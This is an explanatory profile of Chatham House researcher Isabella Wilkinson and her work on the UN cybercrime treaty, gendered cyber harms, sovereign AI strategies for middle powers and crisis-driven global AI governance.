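# Isabella Wilkinson: career and work on AI governance at Chatham House

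## Education, posts and the move from cybercrime policy to AI

Isabella Wilkinson is a research fellow at Chatham House, the international affairs institute in London, and a doctoral candidate in public policy at the University of Oxford. She works on AI governance, meaning the laws, agreements, standards and institutions that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Before that she worked on cybersecurity and cybercrime policy, including the role of companies and civil society groups when states negotiate technology rules.

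Chatham House, formally the Royal Institute of International Affairs, was founded in 1920. It publishes research and brings together officials, companies and academics, but it holds no opinions as an institution, and authors are responsible for their own papers. Wilkinson belongs to its Digital Society Programme, a research team that was called the Digital Society Initiative until at least mid-2024. The team's page, *Digital Society Programme*, lists research areas including AI, data governance, disinformation and digital public infrastructure (shared systems such as digital identity and payments). The team starts from the view that governance lags behind technology and that companies have become centres of power alongside states.

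Much of the debate on AI governance concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time, and the companies that build them. Some writers define the term more narrowly. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), for example, uses it only for highly capable foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many tasks) whose abilities could be dangerous. Under that definition, someone has to test a model to determine whether it counts as frontier AI, because its size and price alone are not enough to tell.

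Governments have set up AI safety institutes (AISIs) partly for that purpose, and some now have "security" in their names instead of "safety". These public bodies test advanced models and advise their governments on the risks. Ziosi, Dennis and colleagues (2024) report in *AISIs’ Roles in Domestic and International Governance* that experts at an Oxford workshop also saw the institutes as developers of standards and as coordinators. Being part of the state helps with testing, because some evaluations involve national security and only bodies with the authority to handle sensitive information may run them.

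### Career

Wilkinson earned a BSc in International Relations and History at the London School of Economics and an MA in Democracy and Governance at Georgetown University. According to her Chatham House profile, she then worked as a research associate in the institute's International Security Programme, where she covered cybersecurity, cybercrime and gender. She also sat on the editorial team of the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, Chatham House's academic journal. Her contributor note for the journal lists a 2023 visiting fellowship at The Hague Program for International Cybersecurity, a research programme at Leiden University.

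Wilkinson was on the 2022 "35 under 35" list, according to the same note. CIDOB (2022), the Barcelona Centre for International Affairs, draws up the list with support from Banco Santander to identify people aged 35 or younger who may become leaders in fields such as government, business, the media and academia. That year's forum for the people on the list, held online on 8 November, was about the European Union's "digital strategic autonomy". The programme included the question of how the EU could develop digital sovereignty while the United States and China compete. Wilkinson's later co-authored paper on sovereign AI addresses a similar question for a wider set of countries.

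By June 2024 she was a research fellow in the Digital Society team. Her author notes suggest roughly when AI became prominent in her work. The note in *The role of the private sector in combatting gendered cyber harms* (2024), by Wilkinson, Hofstetter and colleagues, describes her field as security and governance in cyberspace and technology, the online information environment and gender inclusion, and does not mention AI. Her current profile begins with the geopolitics of technology governance, "specifically AI", and also lists disinformation and new centres of decision-making power.

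Outside the institute, she co-chairs Women in International Security UK with Kristin Thue, according to the organisation's *Meet our leadership team* page. She has also been a guest author for the American law and security website Just Security, whose *Isabella Wilkinson* page carries the same biography as Chatham House's.

### The UN cybercrime treaty

While Wilkinson was working on cybercrime, the largest negotiation in the field was over a United Nations treaty. The treaty grew out of a disagreement about the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention, which has for more than twenty years set out what counts as cybercrime and how police forces should cooperate across borders. Nearly 70 states had joined the convention by 2023, but Russia had long objected that it lacked global relevance and threatened state sovereignty. Russia championed a UN resolution to draft a new treaty, and the resolution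 passed in December 2019 despite opposition from many Western states and civil society groups.

In *Non-State Stakeholder Engagement in the UN Process to Develop a Convention*, a short talk at the Octopus Conference, the Council of Europe's cybercrime meeting, Wilkinson (2021) argued that non-state groups, especially civil society and under-represented groups, should have a meaningful chance to take part in the UN talks on a cybercrime treaty. Her argument was partly that good cybercrime policy depends on the knowledge and contacts of people outside government, so officials who exclude them will write a worse treaty. She said policymakers and state representatives could help civil society, technical experts, companies and academics take part. Chatham House was also involved in the process, running training, regional consultations and "Track 1.5" meetings, where officials and outsiders talk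 informally.

Negotiating sessions on the UN cybercrime treaty began early in 2022. By the summer of 2023 the states had a draft of more than 60 articles but still disagreed on several points, which Chatham House's *What is the UN cybercrime treaty and why does it matter?* (2023) sets out. The disagreement over scope centred on the distinction between cyber-dependent and cyber-enabled crimes. Cyber-dependent crimes cannot exist without computers. In a ransomware attack, for example, the attacker breaks into a system, encrypts the data and demands payment to unlock it. Cyber-enabled crimes are older offences, such as bank fraud or the sexual exploitation of children, that technology has made faster or larger in scale.

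Almost everyone wanted the treaty to cover ransomware. The EU states, the US, the UK, Japan and Australia wanted to add very few cyber-enabled crimes, mainly offences involving child sexual abuse. A group that included Russia, China, Belarus, Nicaragua and Cuba wanted many more, and some of their proposals would have restricted speech. One would have criminalised using digital technology to incite "subversive" activities. China proposed an offence of spreading false information that could cause serious social disorder. Critics objected that governments could use such provisions against journalists and political opponents, as some already did with their national cybercrime laws. A long list of offences could also criminalise people unintentionally. For example, a loosely worded article might apply to security researchers who break into systems to find and report flaws. Technical experts can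 spot such problems in a draft where diplomats may miss them, which gives some support to Wilkinson's practical argument for including experts.

A treaty with a short list of crimes could still be broad. Some of the states that wanted few offences were willing to let governments use the treaty to exchange evidence on any crime that leaves a digital trace, which could now be nearly every crime. Human rights safeguards therefore mattered a good deal, since interception and the collection of traffic data intrude on privacy whatever the offence. Some states would accept one general article on human rights. Others wanted the treaty to name particular agreements and repeat the commitment throughout. A smaller group wanted no mention at all, and pointed out that the UN conventions on corruption and organised crime had worked without one. Chatham House favoured specific and repeated references, arguing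 that these bind the states that apply the treaty. The June 2023 draft fell well short of that. States were to act consistently with international human rights law, but the draft named only one instrument, the Convention on the Rights of the Child, and only in one place.

The states also disagreed about gender. Chile, Canada and the UK backed a commitment to "mainstreaming a gender perspective". In extradition cases, for example, wording on gender identity could allow a state to refuse to hand over a suspect who would be punished for their gender identity at home. Opponents replied that states define sex and gender differently and would never agree on the language, or asked why the treaty should single out women and girls among vulnerable groups.

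Negotiators settled the treaty's text in 2024, after Iran forced votes on deleting several human rights safeguards and lost them all, according to the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime's *The final call*. More than 70 states signed the treaty in Hanoi in October 2025. It takes effect only after 40 states have ratified it, and in March 2026 the Wikipedia article *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* listed one ratification, by Qatar.

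Wilkinson's question of 2021 remains open. Pielemeier, Hickok and Anjum (2026), in *Shaping the UN Cybercrime Convention*, describe a January 2026 meeting at which states failed to agree on how outside groups may take part in running the treaty. Under the draft being discussed, an outside organisation would have to apply separately for each session, and its speakers could not refer to the situation in any particular country. Since police practice and legal safeguards differ between countries, speakers could say little of use about either. The three write for the Global Network Initiative, which campaigns on free expression and privacy and wants access for groups like itself, so they are not neutral. But they list specific restrictions, which they find tighter in several respects than the rules under the UN's corruption and organised crime conventions. The states have postponed the matter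 until January 2027.

### Companies and gendered cyber harms

Companies, one of several groups of outsiders in the treaty talks, are the main subject of the 2024 paper on gendered cyber harms, which Wilkinson wrote with Julia-Silvana Hofstetter, James Shires and Mardiya Siba Yahaya and which the UK Foreign Office funded. Wilkinson and colleagues ask how the technologies that companies design can cause or reduce such harms. Their definition, taken from an earlier paper in the same project by Shires, Hassib and Swali, covers hate speech and other abusive content, breaches of personal data, and overreach by the state, for instance through cybercrime laws that enforce discriminatory gender norms. One harm tends to lead to another. For example, if a dating app leaks a gay user's location, the user may be harassed and, in some countries, arrested.

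The authors attribute part of the problem to design. Some products are openly made for men or for women, but more often designers assume a male user without saying so. The paper's examples are virtual reality headsets too heavy for the average woman and phones too big for smaller hands. Software can cause worse harm than discomfort. A company may collect location data for advertising, and a third party may buy the data and use it against the people it describes. The case studies include reproductive health data in the United States and data from LGBTIQ+ dating apps. The authors mention generative AI only briefly, as something that could amplify existing harms, for example through deepfakes.

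Technology can also be used for protection, but the paper's evidence from India is mixed. In the state of Telangana, one set of dedicated police teams receives more than 40 per cent of its reports through WhatsApp. In Pune, a police WhatsApp scheme called BuddyCop signed up 100,000 women within six months of its launch in 2017. These figures measure take-up, and the paper does not treat them as proof that women became safer. Only 29 per cent of women in India owned a smartphone, against 48 per cent of men, and many of those women may have shared theirs with relatives. In a 2018 survey of adolescent girls from low-income households, 71 per cent lacked the confidence to go to the police. The paper also reports finding no public information on how the police store the messages and images that complainants send them.

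The paper recommends that companies collect less data, install end-to-end encryption by default, think harder before sharing data with the police, and appoint senior staff responsible for gender who are independent of commercial decisions. All of this costs money, and the paper concedes that insecurity can be profitable, but it argues that companies also want to keep their users' trust, that better security may attract customers, and that privacy law gives firms a reason to comply. This argument is more convincing for social media platforms, whose users can leave, than for data brokers, which sell personal information about people who have mostly never heard of them. A voluntary pledge of the kind the paper suggests for brokers would mean turning away paying customers, so regulation looks much more likely to change what they do.

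### The doctoral question

Wilkinson and colleagues also say that companies increasingly lead in governing technology as well as developing it. Her doctorate examines one case of this. Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, which awarded her a scholarship, describes her subject as the private sector's role in governing the security of advanced AI systems, specifically the "political economy of collective action" among companies in the international bodies that make decisions about it.

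The question is when and why AI companies act together in those bodies. Collective action is difficult because a group can share an interest and still fail to pursue it. Suppose five AI developers would all gain from an international standard for testing models, because governments and customers would trust their products more. Drafting the standard takes expert staff and may require companies to show rivals how their tests work, so each would rather the other four did it. The standard may therefore never appear unless one company gains enough to do the work alone or a government puts companies that stay out at a disadvantage.

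Companies can also act together against the public interest. If a rule would cost all five developers money, they have a reason to oppose it jointly, and they may have less to disagree about than when writing a standard. So evidence that firms cooperate in an international body does not show whether their cooperation makes AI more secure. That depends on what they cooperated on, who gained and who lost, which are the subjects of a study of political economy.

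Wilkinson's work on cybercrime and on AI both concern the role of non-state actors in international negotiations, but frontier AI companies have a much stronger bargaining position than the outside groups in the UN cybercrime treaty talks. In those talks, civil society groups and companies could make statements and hold side events, but states wrote the text and are still arguing over how much outsiders should participate. Frontier AI companies own the models that governments want to regulate and employ many of the people who understand them. An institute that wants to test an unreleased model will usually need the developer's cooperation. In 2021 Wilkinson argued for including outsiders because of what they know, and that argument applies easily to AI developers. It leaves open how much influence they should have once included, and who else will be there to balance them.

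### Colleagues

Wilkinson has so far done her main work on AI with colleagues in the Digital Society Programme, which Alex Krasodomski directs. According to his Chatham House profile, Krasodomski was research director at Demos, a British think tank, until 2022 and co-founded CASM Technology, an AI start-up.

Isabella Wilkinson shares a surname with Rowan Wilkinson, a research associate, so their papers are easy to misattribute. Rowan previously worked for the UN and international charities on development, crisis response and human rights, according to Chatham House's *Rowan Wilkinson* profile. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, March 2026), a paper about how a crisis could lead to global AI rules, lists Rowan first and Isabella third.

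Francisco Javier Varela Sandoval, that paper's fourth author, is a fellow in the programme who studies how countries can develop sovereign AI. According to his Chatham House profile, he held a series of posts in Mexico's federal government from 2008, including one in the Office of the President, and taught economics for several years at ITAM, a university in Mexico City.

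## How middle powers can gain some control over AI

In February and March 2026, Wilkinson and three colleagues published two papers on AI governance in a world where the US and China control most of the technology. The earlier paper, *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (Varela Sandoval, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026), describes four strategies for countries that want a say over AI but cannot match either power. The four authors do not say who wrote which part, so the claims belong to all of them.

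The Chatham House paper defines a middle power as a country that cannot compete with the US and China in AI but still aims to influence how people develop, use and govern it, both at home and internationally. The definition covers countries of very different sizes, including India and Singapore.

All four strategies aim for sovereign AI, which means a country's ability to influence, develop and deploy AI in line with its national interests. It is a matter of degree, and a country can have some of it without building anything. For example, a government that runs its tax office on a foreign model but could switch suppliers within a month has more AI sovereignty than one that could not switch at all.

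### Why governments want it

Dozens of countries now have plans for sovereign AI. The Chatham House authors sort the reasons into national security, economic growth, better public services, bargaining power between the US and China, national values, and dominance in frontier AI, which only the US and China seek.

Part of the security worry is that, under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can compel companies headquartered in the US to hand over data, even if it is stored abroad. So Canada does not have sole control over records in a Toronto data centre run by a US company. The Canadian government warned about such foreign legal claims in a November 2025 white paper.

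Other governments have more domestic aims. Japan hopes that AI will make up for a shrinking workforce. Indonesia has Sahabat-AI, a set of open-source language models for its own languages, developed by a partnership that included the US chip designer NVIDIA. South Korea is more ambitious. It announced a $75 billion investment in June 2025, and its lead strategist wants "full-stack" sovereignty, meaning that no critical part of the system would depend on a foreign company or government. The authors also note that governments could use sovereign systems for repression by automating surveillance.

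These aims require very different amounts of control. A health ministry that wants a chatbot in a local language can adapt someone else's model, while a defence ministry that fears losing access in a war needs hardware and software that nobody abroad can switch off.

### What a country needs

The authors divide the ingredients into primary and secondary building blocks. The primary blocks are the technical foundations: data, frontier models and compute (the chips and data centres that train and run models), along with the investment to pay for them. The secondary blocks are energy, infrastructure, industry, talent and public trust.

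According to the Chatham House paper, private investment in AI in 2024 was far higher in the US, at $109.1 billion, than in China ($9.3 billion) or the UK ($4.5 billion). The Chinese figure leaves out state spending, so it understates China's total investment. The EU is putting €20 billion into AI Factories, a network of shared computing centres. This is about 5 per cent of the $500 billion announced for Stargate, an American data centre programme.

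More money would not make a country self-sufficient, because the supply chain crosses borders at nearly every step. Suppose Thailand wanted a Thai-language model for its hospitals. It would probably need chips that NVIDIA designs in the US and TSMC makes in Taiwan, using machines from ASML in the Netherlands. It would probably also rent computing from a US cloud company and start from an existing model, such as Meta's Llama or one from the Chinese company DeepSeek. American companies need TSMC and ASML too, and the authors conclude that not even the superpowers can be self-sufficient.

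Open-source models reduce the dependence because anyone who has downloaded a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, can keep running it if the developer withdraws. The authors therefore much prefer open models to proprietary ones for countries building AI in the public interest, although no middle power can make Meta or DeepSeek release the next version.

The authors see the most leverage in energy, which they think could be the main bottleneck by 2030, even for the US. The Gulf states have cheap fuel, and Canada, Sweden and Finland have cold climates that make data centres cheaper to cool. Hosting a data centre gives a government bargaining power, though a foreign company may still decide which models run there and who may use them.

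US and Chinese dominance of AI may not last in its present form. In an April 2026 Chatham House paper, Katja Bego argued that trends such as the boom in defence technology could fragment the AI industry and make it harder for one or two actors to dominate. If Bego is right, middle powers will have more suppliers to choose from, and a long commitment to one superpower will look less attractive.

### The four strategies

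A country that specializes tries to become indispensable in one part of the supply chain. The Chatham House authors' main example is the Netherlands, where ASML is the only company in the world that makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the circuits on the most advanced chips. The country must invest heavily in one or two areas years before anyone knows whether they will matter. The strategy fails if the government guesses wrong or if a foreign company buys the result. Google bought DeepMind, a British AI company, for about $500 million in 2014. The authors regard the sale as a major strategic loss, although many people took it as a compliment to British AI, and they want governments to have the power to block such takeovers. Success also brings danger, and the importance of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC does not remove the risk of conflict between China and Taiwan. ASML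 and TSMC are successes picked in hindsight, so they don't show how often this kind of bet fails.

Alignment means committing to either the US or China in exchange for access to its models, investment and security. The United Arab Emirates chose the US and became the first foreign partner in Stargate, with a one-gigawatt cluster of data centres in Abu Dhabi. The UAE could negotiate for access to advanced models because it had cheap electricity and a lot of public money to offer. An aligned country gets good technology quickly and avoids much of the cost of developing it, but it loses access to the rival's technology and may have to accept its partner's standards and regulations. The authors call alignment a bet that the superpower will remain willing and able to provide access.

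They recommend "informed dependence", which means putting the terms in writing, keeping enough engineers in the country to evaluate foreign systems, and preparing a way out. Written terms have limited value because a middle power has no court or police force that can make the US or China honour them. By July 2026 the US had temporarily limited access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6, apparently at the president's discretion, according to Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026). The engineers and the way out therefore seem more important than the written terms.

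Countries can also pool their money, computing and bargaining power. Losing a whole continent would hurt a supplier far more than losing one small customer, and a superpower finds it harder to isolate a country that belongs to a bloc. The EU has gone furthest, with joint supercomputers, common research funding and the AI Act, which sets the same rules in every member state. Some people have proposed building a model jointly, much as European countries created Airbus to compete with the dominant aircraft makers. Each member gives up some freedom to choose its own rules and suppliers, and they all have to agree on who hosts the computers and who owns the research.

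Sharing fails when members do not trust each other enough to keep their agreements. EU members still depend overwhelmingly on US companies for cloud services and frontier models, despite much talk about European sovereignty. The authors think smaller groups, such as the Nordic countries, may coordinate more easily. In June 2026 the EU launched a Technological Sovereignty Package, and Orange Wang reported in the *South China Morning Post* that a Chinese academic thought European sovereignty might prove an "illusion". The academic also urged Beijing to make its products indispensable to middle powers. This advice was for a competitor of the EU, but the weakness is real, because a bloc would lose its bargaining power if its members each accepted a separate offer.

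Finally, a country can hedge by combining suppliers and keeping independent systems only where it most needs them. Japan uses NVIDIA chips, US cloud companies and US frontier models, works with its own SoftBank on telecommunications, and pays for Japanese-language models for government services. To hedge well, a government has to require that its systems work with several suppliers' products, and it needs skilled staff to make them work together. It should also reserve money for a sudden change. Buying from both the US and China may make both suspicious. The paper's main concern is gradual lock-in, as a government's data formats, software connections and staff training come to fit one company's products.

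Japan's example also suggests a problem that the paper does not stress. A government that buys from three American companies can protect itself against the failure or prices of any one of them, but an order from Washington could affect all three. Hedging against such an order means also using models from other countries, which at the frontier still mostly means using Chinese ones.

### How well the evidence supports the strategies

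The Chatham House authors worked mainly from governments' strategy documents, with news, company and academic sources for context. They chose countries partly by the Global AI Index 2024, which ranks 83 countries on AI implementation, innovation and investment. They wanted variety as well as strength, and included both Singapore, ranked third, and Vietnam, ranked 58th. They also looked for a national plan related to AI and prospects for regional cooperation. To check and add to their findings, they held workshops and anonymized, informal interviews with people building sovereign AI. The places they list for this work are France, Belgium, the UK, Thailand, Singapore and Vietnam, but not Japan or the UAE, their main examples of hedging and alignment.

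Strategy documents are good evidence of what governments want, or want others to think they want, but weaker evidence of what they achieve. The paper looked for countries with plans, so it cannot show whether having a plan helps. Its interviewees build sovereign AI for a living, which gives them a reason to think it worthwhile, and their anonymity makes their claims hard to check. The paper also does not measure how much control any country had before and after it chose a strategy, or test whether countries that follow its advice gain more control. The advice is still reasonable, and the four strategies are a useful way to classify what governments are doing.

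### Britain and the Tech Prosperity Deal

*Trading Sovereignty for Scale?*, an autumn 2025 Just Security article about a technology deal between the US and the UK, contains an earlier version of this reasoning. Isabella Wilkinson is very probably the author, since her author page there lists an article with the same photograph of Donald Trump and Keir Starmer. The article discusses specializing, sharing and picking a side, but does not present hedging as a separate option.

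The two governments announced the Tech Prosperity Deal on 16 September 2025. It covered AI infrastructure, nuclear power, quantum technology and joint research, and US firms promised $200 billion alongside it. The author describes the whole sum as investment in Britain's AI ecosystem, which probably overstates AI's share. Kirkwood (2026), in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*, puts the pledges from technology companies such as Microsoft, NVIDIA and OpenAI at £31 billion, about a fifth of the total.

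The Just Security author accepts that Britain cannot win a race against the US and China, which together hold over 90 per cent of the world's AI supercomputers. But the author objects that Britain negotiated as if it were weak, despite its "relative strength". It had an influential research system, skilled people, fairly good public data and plans for public computing. Nobody had forced it to deepen its dependence on American companies or to move away from the EU on technology. The author calls the deal an "unnecessary and premature capitulation", though not an irreversible one.

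The author expects several kinds of harm. British start-ups may struggle against much larger American rivals, or be bought by them. The deal mentions access for US firms to British datasets such as Biobank. The author compares this with the 2023 contract for the American company Palantir to build a data platform for the National Health Service, a contract that doctors' representatives criticised. Companies close to the Trump administration, such as Oracle, could also gain influence over British policy by supplying the infrastructure that the government uses.

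Britain was strong for a middle power, ranking fourth in the Global AI Index, but its private investment in AI was only about 4 per cent of America's. Its assets are also harder to bargain with than the UAE's. An American company that wants Abu Dhabi's electricity has to build in Abu Dhabi, but it can hire a British researcher and move them to California. The author shows that Britain had things American companies wanted, but not that it would have got better terms by holding out.

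### The case for deploying first

Supporters of the deal first argue that delay does harm. The Bennett School (2025), a public policy school at Cambridge, says one side of the British debate stresses scale and access to advanced computing, so that public services can start using AI sooner. Wired-Gov's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, a copy of a commentary from the defence think tank RUSI, argues that Britain and Canada lack the resources to keep pace with the superpowers in building artificial general intelligence (AI that matches human reasoning), so they should put narrower systems to work in areas such as farming, shipbuilding and healthcare. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, think that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. According to the Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age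 of AI*, countries that fail to use AI at scale may lose competitiveness and eventually some of their sovereignty.

This is a good answer to anyone who wants Britain to wait until it can build everything itself, but the Chatham House authors do not want that. They too say that AI brings national advantages only when people use it widely, and they warn that too much emphasis on research can hinder deployment. The Just Security author does ask the government to establish what AI can do for British people before it invests on this scale, but does not estimate what Britain would lose by waiting.

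The deployment argument is weaker on control. If hospitals across Britain relied on an American model to read scans, patients might benefit at once, but a foreign government could threaten to limit access suddenly, which would do far more damage than it would today. The Bennett School argues that control matters more than where the technology comes from, and proposes that a rising share of public spending on AI should go to domestic firms. The July 2026 comment from Chatham House makes a narrower proposal that Britain keep enough computing power at home to run critical systems, without trying to match the superpowers. Hospitals could then use the best American model for daily work and keep an open model ready on computers in Britain. That would cost extra and the backup might be worse, but the hospitals would not have to wait for a British frontier model.

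### What has happened since

The deal soon stalled over agricultural products, digital taxes and online safety rules. Talks restarted by February 2026, but Kirkwood reported in late October that the governments still disagreed on tax and online safety, and that companies had abandoned some of their investments. Britain's digital services tax takes 2 per cent of what large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces earn from British users. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, said in 2025 that the deal did not cover this tax. In August 2026, after the Trump administration threatened a 100 per cent tariff and warned that this was "not a bluff", the British government said it was open to reconsidering the tax (Ventura, 2026, *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*).

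These events support the warning that a dependent country faces pressure on matters outside the original deal. They give less support to the claim that Britain had already surrendered its autonomy, because the tax was still in place in October and Britain had tightened its online rules in June 2026 by banning social media for under-16s. The deal also rested on an informal memorandum that bound neither side, so Britain had no firm guarantee of the investment.

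In October 2026, Wilkinson returned to the subject of Britain's dependence on the US in an article about defence, *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026). Cole and Wilkinson describe "kill switch" anxieties in Westminster and say some policymakers worry about deepening Britain's dependence on an ally they do not trust. In September, Andy Burnham, who had replaced Starmer as prime minister that summer, announced a partnership with the US on military AI and autonomous systems. Cole and Wilkinson expect Britain to keep relying on American technology. They call for mandatory testing, openness about how the armed forces use AI, and a British effort to shape the rules. These proposals are close to the informed dependence described in the February paper.

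Burnham had signed a different kind of agreement with Ukraine in August. Britain became the first foreign partner with access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, where it can train military systems on battlefield data. In return, it offers research and the support of its AI industry. This looks like a promising case of sharing because each country has something the other lacks, although it does not replace American chips or frontier models.

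Britain has also sought partners in Europe. In October it expanded a technology agreement with Germany that includes quantum technology (Woollacott, 2026, *UK and Germany target deeper tech collaboration with expanded deal*). In November Shepherd (2026), in *UK-EU ‘digital partnership’ proposals welcomed by industry stakeholders*, described proposals for closer work with the EU on AI and cybersecurity. The Just Security author had written that the deal with Washington would not prevent Britain from making technology deals with the EU, but that policymakers hoping for closer cooperation on AI might be disappointed. The November proposals fit the first prediction, but it is too early to judge the second. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) urges Britain to help promote cooperation among middle powers, and RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment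 Race* recommends that Britain combine expertise, resources and standards with Canada.

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that middle powers should build up their own capacity without trying to become self-sufficient or cutting off valuable partners. Joint purchasing and shared computing could give Britain and its partners more choice of suppliers. But limits on the most dangerous uses of AI would have to bind the countries that build the most powerful systems. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) wants Britain to use its G20 presidency to press for global guardrails, but says it will need the support of the US and China.

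## Why global AI rules may have to wait for a crisis

Middle powers can reduce their dependence on foreign AI, but setting limits on the most powerful systems requires the US and China. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson and colleagues argue that neither country will accept binding limits under present conditions. They think rapid progress may become possible only after an AI crisis makes inaction worse than cooperation, so they advise governments and companies to prepare for one now. As with the February paper, the four authors do not say who wrote which part.

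Their claim is about binding global rules at the frontier. They accept that countries can already cooperate to a limited extent in narrow areas.

### What blocks an agreement

The authors describe four barriers, starting with the rivalry between the US and China. Each fears the other will reach artificial general intelligence first and gain an advantage nobody can match. The US sees no reason to restrict its companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home, and for now it prefers to shield them from regulation altogether. China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. Without inspections, a treaty would be worth little, because if both countries promised not to train a certain kind of model, each would suspect the other of training one in secret.

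International institutions are too weak to make governments agree on AI rules. The UN generally cannot override governments on technology, and it works by consensus, so its texts tend to contain only what the most reluctant members will accept. The US has also withdrawn from several international bodies, including the World Health Organization. Summits seem unlikely to bring agreement either. According to Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026), the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi that February, where Indian officials expected a quarter of a million people, was probably too crowded to produce a meaningful agreement.

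Companies also know far more about AI than regulators do, and spend far more on it. Britain committed £100 million over two years when it announced its AI Safety Institute in 2023, which Wilkinson and colleagues say is less than major AI labs spend in a week. The EU allocated €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act, while industry estimates put the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 at $527 billion. The second comparison exaggerates the problem, because regulators don't need to build data centres to inspect models. But they do need skilled staff, computing time and access to the models, and most have to rely on what developers report or voluntarily let them see.

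The last barrier is disagreement about basic facts. Trust in media, government and scientific institutions has fallen in many democracies. Companies run most of the tests on their own models, and researchers are still learning to explain why a model behaves as it does. Governments will struggle to agree on rules for a model if they disagree about whether it is dangerous.

The rivalry seems the most important of these barriers. If Washington and Beijing both wanted rules, they could pay for inspectors and compel their companies to open up, and the UN's weakness would matter less. The argument therefore depends mainly on whether a crisis would change what those two governments want.

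### How a crisis could break the deadlock

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a rare, highly visible shock that draws attention to a problem and can overcome political resistance to addressing it. Suppose a government opposes an international rule requiring AI companies to report serious failures, because it fears that reporting will slow its own companies down. Then an AI failure freezes payments in a dozen countries for a week. Opposing the rule is now politically riskier for the government than accepting it, and ministers who would normally object keep quiet. The opportunity is short, because attention soon moves elsewhere and the old objections return.

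The paper takes its types of crisis from the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*. People might deliberately misuse AI, for example to engineer a pathogen. A system might malfunction, as when an autonomous weapon misidentifies a target. Or countries might depend so heavily on a few AI providers that their simultaneous failure would disrupt banks, hospitals and food distribution.

Four factors decide whether such a crisis leads to lasting rules. People must frame the event as a shared international threat rather than one company's accident. Someone must have the authority to act quickly, and others must accept that authority as legitimate. Decisions need an institutional pathway to take effect, such as a legal mandate or an international forum. Finally, the main governments and companies need incentives to keep the new rules after the emergency. In their conclusion, the authors add technical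 tools for intervening in AI systems as a fifth condition.

They cite the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear disaster as an example. Afterwards, states agreed on binding nuclear safety conventions that Cold War tensions had blocked. They could negotiate at the International Atomic Energy Agency, which already existed, and they could not ignore the threat to life across borders.

### Three earlier crises

To find out what makes the difference, the authors did desk research and interviewed crisis experts in 2025, whom they identify only by number. They chose three crises that differed in their impact and in how governments responded.

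The main success is the response to the financial crisis of 2007–08, which began in the American market for subprime mortgages (home loans to risky borrowers) and wiped out more than $2 trillion in assets worldwide. All the major economies suffered at once, which gave them a reason to cooperate. Experts understood how financial panic spreads, and central banks and finance ministries already had the staff and powers to respond. The G20 became the main forum for economic coordination, and the Financial Stability Board replaced a weaker predecessor. The Basel III agreement set new rules on the capital banks must hold. Regulators also began scoring banks by their importance to the global system, and those above a set threshold automatically face closer supervision and higher capital requirements. Poorer countries had little say in these reforms, although the crisis had hurt them too.

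The WannaCry ransomware attack of May 2017 is closest to Isabella Wilkinson's earlier work on cybersecurity. WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It affected over a third of the trusts that run National Health Service (NHS) hospitals, forced them to cancel appointments and procedures, and cost the NHS £92 million. The global cost was about $8 billion, by one estimate. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. An independent researcher stopped the spread on the evening the attack began by buying a domain name.

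Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was new, but it had enough technical credibility to coordinate the response, partly through informal contacts with companies. Britain later centralised its handling of cyber crises. Internationally, the attack changed much less, because no institution had jurisdiction or a plan ready. It did help states clarify that attacks on services such as healthcare were unacceptable, although UN experts had already developed norms for state behaviour in cyberspace in 2015.

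COVID-19 was a global crisis that failed to produce strong international cooperation. Officials recorded more than 7 million deaths, and estimates of excess deaths (deaths beyond the number expected in normal times) range from 19.2 million to 36.3 million. But the WHO had no enforcement powers, and national policies varied from Sweden's mostly voluntary measures to China's strict "zero-COVID" policy. Governments argued about the origin of the virus, competed for vaccines and blamed one another. The World Health Assembly later adopted a Pandemic Agreement, but important commitments in it, including those on fair access to vaccines, are non-binding.

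The pandemic was by far the deadliest of the three crises, so the amount of harm does not determine how much governance follows. The authors conclude that the prospects for governance are best after a crisis that has an undeniable cause and hurts all the major powers equally, in a field with trusted experts and existing institutions.

Their lessons also partly conflict. They conclude from the financial crisis that broad economic shocks offer the best chance of comprehensive rules, and from WannaCry that responses to narrow technical crises are easier to coordinate. An AI incident that engineers can handle informally may therefore be too small to make presidents act. WannaCry is much stronger support for the advice to build national technical teams than for the hope of a global agreement.

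### What governments and companies should prepare

The best-known recommendation is for states to draft off-the-shelf agreements, treaties or protocols written in advance that they can adopt quickly when a crisis makes it politically possible. The authors cite the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which phases down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerant gases, under the Montreal Protocol. A complete US-led draft was ready years before governments were willing to adopt it, so they could agree relatively quickly once they were willing. Informal talks alongside the official ones had let countries try out ideas without committing themselves.

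A draft of global AI rules would need a fixed core that sets out their scope, main obligations and general approach to compliance. Other parts would be modular, so governments could choose those that fit the crisis. Existing bodies would do as much of the enforcement as possible. The draft would also contain "red lines", or agreed descriptions of unacceptable risks. If investigators found that someone had used AI to design a biological weapon, for instance, that could trigger an agreed procedure for reporting the threat to other states.

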